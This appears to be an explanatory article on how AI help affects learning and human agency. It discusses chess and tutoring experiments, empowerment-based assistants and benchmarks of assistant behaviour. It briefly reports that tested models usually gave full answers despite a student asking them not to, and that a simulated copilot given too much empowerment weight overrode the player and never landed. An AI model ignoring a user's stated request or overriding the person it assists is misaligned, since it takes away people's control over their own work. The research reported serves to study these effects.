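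The tutor, unlike the chatbot, had both the solutions and an instruction to give hints, and the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. The practice problems also counted towards grades, which gave students a good reason to copy. The better design only prevented harm, since students with the tutor learned no more than those with a textbook. Students with the tutor still thought they had done better in the exam, and students with the plain chatbot did not realise that they had done worse.

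### A button that reveals the best move

Two members of the Turkish team, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, then worked with Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD on a longer experiment with 216 chess club members. The players had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, as Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. For 12 weeks, they played practice games against a computer set to their level.

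*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' description of the platform, explains how the two versions differed. Both alerted players to an important opportunity without saying what it was. After players moved, both told them whether they had found the best move and explained it if they had missed it. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they played.

Players without the button improved by 64 percent over the 12 weeks, and players with it by 30 percent. The difference was still there weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine.

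The players with the button knew that overusing it would hurt them. One pointed out that it wouldn't help them win games against humans later. But they pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would want in future, 40 percent chose training with no tips, the most popular answer. These players lacked self-control more than information, so a warning about overuse would probably have done little. Both beginners and advanced players overused the button. Having it did less harm to players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still did worse than similar players without it.

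Players with the button also finished 24 percent fewer practice games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24 percent fewer games would reduce a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent. Less practice could therefore explain almost half of the gap, and the rest would come from learning less in each game. The harm seemed to come from requests in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability, while requests in very easy or very hard positions had little effect. This finding is less secure than the main result because players chose when to ask.

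The experiment had no randomly chosen group that trained without AI. Both groups improved more than club members outside the study, but those members may have been less motivated. A leaderboard also ranked players partly on their performance, and this may have encouraged them to press the button.

### When an unused option does harm

Economists usually assume that an extra option can't make a person worse off, because she can ignore it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show how this can fail if ignoring it takes self-control. In their model, a person's payoff in each period is

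*r* − *α*(*τ* − *r*)² + *δr*′,

where *r* is the immediate reward from what she does and *r*′ is the reward it brings in the next period, which she multiplies by *δ* because it comes later. The largest immediate reward she could have had is *τ*, and *α* is how hard she finds it to resist.

In this example with invented numbers, Hanna is 22 and can either take a small job worth 100 points now or work on her own game, which is worth the equivalent of 200 points later. Her chance of succeeding at either is 50 percent alone and 90 percent with AI. The effort of resisting temptation subtracts the square of the immediate points she gives up, divided by 100.

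| Hanna's choice | No AI exists | AI exists, but she works alone | She uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | 50 | 50 − 16 = 34 | 90 |
| Her own game | 100 − 25 = 75 | 100 − 81 = 19 | 180 − 81 = 99 |

Before AI, she would choose her own game and get 75 points. Once AI exists, resisting it is so tiring that if she insists on working alone, she does better to take the small job, which gives her 34. AI therefore lowers her score and leads her to drop her ambition even though she never uses it. If she uses AI for her own game, she gets 99 points, but in the model she then learns nothing, and the table doesn't include the later value of the skills she would have gained.

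Fudenberg and Levine also find cases in which AI leads people to learn more, because it makes staying unskilled less attractive. Their model assumes that skilled people do better without AI, which is doubtful for a lot of work today. But it explains why a chess player might reasonably want someone to remove their access to AI help.

### Restrictions can backfire

Fischer and colleagues expected students to learn more if they had to read alone before using an AI tutor. They gave one group the tutor for the whole 25-minute study session and made another wait 10 minutes. Compared with students who had no AI, the first group scored 0.34 SD higher on the test. The group that waited scored 0.13 SD higher, which could have been chance. The difference between the two AI groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the wait may not have hurt learning, but it didn't bring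 the expected benefit. Students who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor became available, which may have interrupted their reading.

This tutor explained an economics textbook and could not answer the test questions for students, whereas the chess button did for players exactly what they were trying to learn to do. Twenty-five minutes is also too short for people to develop the kind of reliance that grew over 12 weeks of chess. Even in this experiment, students who said they procrastinated less gained more from the tutor.

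People can also use AI after trying something themselves. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. AI feedback on failures improved later performance and feedback on successes reduced it, yet players were far more likely to seek feedback after a success. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research in which training with older chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, a small gain that would let a player score about 52 percent against a former equal. The computer was the opponent, so players still had to find every move themselves.

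### Counting what a person can bring about

The chess players with the button had more control over the help they got and learned less about chess. A designer who wants to give people more control therefore has to decide what they should control. Some AI researchers have tried to define this mathematically, using a measure called empowerment. It is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

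*E* = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)],

where *A* is what the person does and *S* is the state of the world afterwards. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is large if many different things could happen. The second is large if we still can't tell what will happen once we know what the person did. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions.

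If each action has only one possible result, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results a person can choose from. Suppose Hanna, at eight, can make four games by herself. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With an assistant she can choose among 16 games, which gives her 4 bits. The assistant's effect on her own ability depends on how she uses the assistant.

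| Hanna's situation (invented figures) | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before her first use | 16 games, 4 bits | 4 games, 2 bits |
| After a year of tinkering | 16 games, 4 bits | 8 games, 3 bits |
| After a year of one-line requests | 16 games, 4 bits | 2 games, 1 bit |

A company that measured her empowerment only while she was using its product would find no difference between the two habits.

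The measure does distinguish control from good results. Suppose an assistant produces one of 16 excellent games at random, whatever Hanna types. Her typing doesn't reduce the 4 bits of uncertainty about which game she will get, so her empowerment is zero. She also has no control by Maier and Seligman's definition.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that this measure is not clearly connected to people's ability to reach their goals. They propose estimating the chance that a person would reach each possible goal if she wanted to, squaring these chances, adding them up and taking the base-2 logarithm. If Hanna had a 50 percent chance of making each of 16 games, the sum would be 16 × 0.25 = 4, and she would have 2 bits, the same as if she were certain to make whichever of four games she chose. Their measure also accounts for people's limitations,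 so an option that Hanna would never find adds nothing.

Heitzig and Potham deliberately treat all goals alike, so that an AI doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. This protects Hanna from an assistant that overrides her goals based on a prediction of what is best for her. But an assistant could raise her score by enabling her to make a dozen trivial fox games, without helping her make the one game she has dreamed of for years.

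### Assistants that try to increase people's options

Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment instead of guessing the person's goal. In one simulation, a person on a grid wanted to reach a particular square but was surrounded by blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant tried to guess the goal from among all the squares, the person reached it in half of the trials, because the assistant sometimes put a block on it. When the assistant tried to increase the number of places the person could reach, the person always reached the goal, though by a longer route. Guessing worked better when there were only two possible goals and the right one was among them.

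They also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent of the time with one that received an extra reward for a rough version of empowerment. The second copilot mostly slowed and steadied the craft so that players could steer it. Players had the copilot throughout, so the result doesn't show whether they became better pilots.

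When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because hovering kept the craft free to go anywhere, and so it never landed. Ambitious people often have to give up options. If Hanna commits three years to one game, she can't make others in that time, so an assistant that maximised her options would have to discourage her.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a way to estimate empowerment from patterns in past experience. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming, with an assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make. To train it, the researchers used a language model to estimate the likelihood of each possible continuation of a program, and kept the longest one above a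 chosen threshold.

Suppose the limit is 50 percent and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 95, 90, 85 and 40 percent. The first three together have a probability of about 73 percent, but adding the fourth would reduce it to 29 percent, below the limit. The assistant therefore learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a test with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people were 31 percent more likely to accept them. These results are encouraging for experienced programmers, who rarely need to practise writing routine code. But beginners may not yet have learned to write the code that a language model can easily predict.

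Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that an assistant trained to help one user reduced a bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of computer-generated grids, depending on the conditions. One of the paper's everyday examples is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work.

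None of these experiments measured what people could do afterwards without the assistant. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes making this measurement a standard test of whether AI preserves agency. It suggests warning signs such as people attempting fewer things alone and becoming more distressed when the assistant is unavailable.

### How ordinary assistants behave

Testing an assistant's behaviour is much faster than following its users for years. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on six kinds of behaviour, using AI to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and to mark the models' replies.

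| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not steering people away from their own values | 41.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Not posing as a friend or professional | 37.2% |
| Correcting misinformation | 30.7% |
| Encouraging learning | 30.5% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 12.8% |

In the tests of learning, the imaginary student asked for guidance and asked the assistant not to give the answer, which is how users should behave under the conditional view. The typical reply still explained every step and stated the answer at the end.

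The scores depend on debatable judgements. Sturgeon and colleagues checked them by having 468 people mark some of the replies. On encouraging learning, the people's average marks agreed only weakly with the AI's, at 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One kind of support for agency can also conflict with another. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting users' values, which the researchers tested with odd preferences such as caring more about palindromic numbers than about money.

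Newer models still have problems. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations with teenagers and adults. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1 percent. In learning, for example, the researchers count guiding a student's reasoning as beneficial and completing her task without any instruction as harmful. The figures also cover matters such as health, privacy and relationships, so they can't show whether support for agency has improved since 2025. Both benchmarks used simulated users, so neither could measure whether people become more or less capable.

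### Do people choose the harder mode?

Many commercial assistants now include modes similar to both of the Turkish tools. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google and Anthropic offer similar modes. These modes ask questions and give hints instead of starting with the answer. Students can usually switch back to the ordinary assistant, so a study mode works only while they choose to use it, and they are most likely to leave it when a problem gets hard.

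ChatGPT also suggests taking a break during long sessions. This may help people who lose track of time, but Anthropic's survey found no link between the time people spent with Claude and how capable they felt. It might be more useful to remind Hanna that she had asked for the full answer to 18 of her last 20 problems. But the chess players carried on despite already knowing something similar about themselves.

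There is little public evidence on how often people choose study modes. In the Sierra Leone trial, the researchers restricted students to Gemini's guided mode, so the trial's success doesn't show that students would have chosen that mode themselves. In Tennessee, pupils had access to a tutor that withheld answers, but they seldom used it.

Some people say they want this kind of help. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides people in asking AI for help while they solve problems. Its users did not improve more than a comparison group on questionnaires about managing their own learning, but several wanted to keep using it. One described it as a middle ground between staying stuck and giving up the chance to learn. People who want such a tool after a study session may still find it much harder to choose the night before a deadline.

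### Quick answers and company profits

If people prefer quick answers, an assistant that withholds them may lose its users to one that doesn't. Sharma and colleagues found that users were more likely to approve of conversations that could disempower them. But preferences depend on when people are asked. The chess players wanted the button during a difficult game, but many preferred not to have it once the training was over. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers train assistants on signals of empowerment as well as users' immediate satisfaction. The programmers in Ellis and colleagues' test preferred the assistant that did less, which shows that leaving people the important decisions can also be good for business.

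Companies' interests depend partly on how they make money. A company that sells advertising or charges for each request earns more when people use its assistant more. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computing, but it still benefits if customers feel they can't cancel. It may lose a subscription when its AI tutor succeeds in teaching a customer to work alone. Sturgeon and colleagues note that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called social media feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", which suggests the industry is aware of what can happen when companies profit from people's attention.

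Schools and employers can change these incentives, because they pay for assistants and have reasons to care whether people learn. A school could refuse to buy an AI tutor unless independent tests showed that using it improved pupils' later work without it. This wouldn't help a teenager who uses a free chatbot at home. Employers might not demand such evidence if they mainly want work finished this week and don't expect to keep their junior staff for long.

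Liu and colleagues doubt that surface-level changes will be enough and want developers to design assistants to support people's long-term ability. The Turkish and chess results suggest that small changes, such as different instructions or one fewer button, can still have a large effect. But the Turkish tutor only prevented a loss, so making students more capable than a textbook does may require deeper changes.

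### Who should decide when to withhold help?

Teachers have long faced the assistance dilemma, which *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes as the tension between supporting learners and holding back so that they learn. A teacher knows that her pupils are there to learn, but an assistant often doesn't know why someone is asking. If Hanna at 40 wants an invoice by noon, a series of guiding questions about bookkeeping would insult her and waste her time.

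Designers could avoid much of this problem by asking people what they want to get better at. Hanna might choose to struggle with game design and have the assistant do her accounts. Poulidis similarly argues in INSEAD Knowledge for limiting help on problems that are hard but manageable and allowing it freely elsewhere. To do this, the assistant would have to judge Hanna's ability accurately and probably keep a detailed record of her work.

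In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani proposed making learners wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints in a session. The chess experiment tested neither idea, and the wait that Fischer and colleagues imposed did not help. A short delay on each request may work differently from ten minutes without a tutor, but it is too early to impose one on everyone.

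Restrictions are easier to justify for children, whose parents and teachers already make many choices for them. With adults, it matters who sets the limit. A company that removes the answer button because it thinks people should work harder overrules them, while one that lets people remove the button themselves, and makes it slow to restore, helps them keep a decision they have made. Some people would object that someone who wants help at midnight has as much right to decide then as when they set the limit that morning. The objection is fair when the stakes are low or circumstances have changed, so people would need some way to lift the limit in an emergency.

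Another round of the chess experiment could show how much paternalism is necessary. At the start of each week, one group would choose whether to have the button that week, while other groups would always have it or never have it. If most of the players given a choice gave up the button and improved about as much as those who never had it, companies could leave the same choice to their users. If most kept it and fell behind, designers would have to decide whether to protect people's skills against their wishes.
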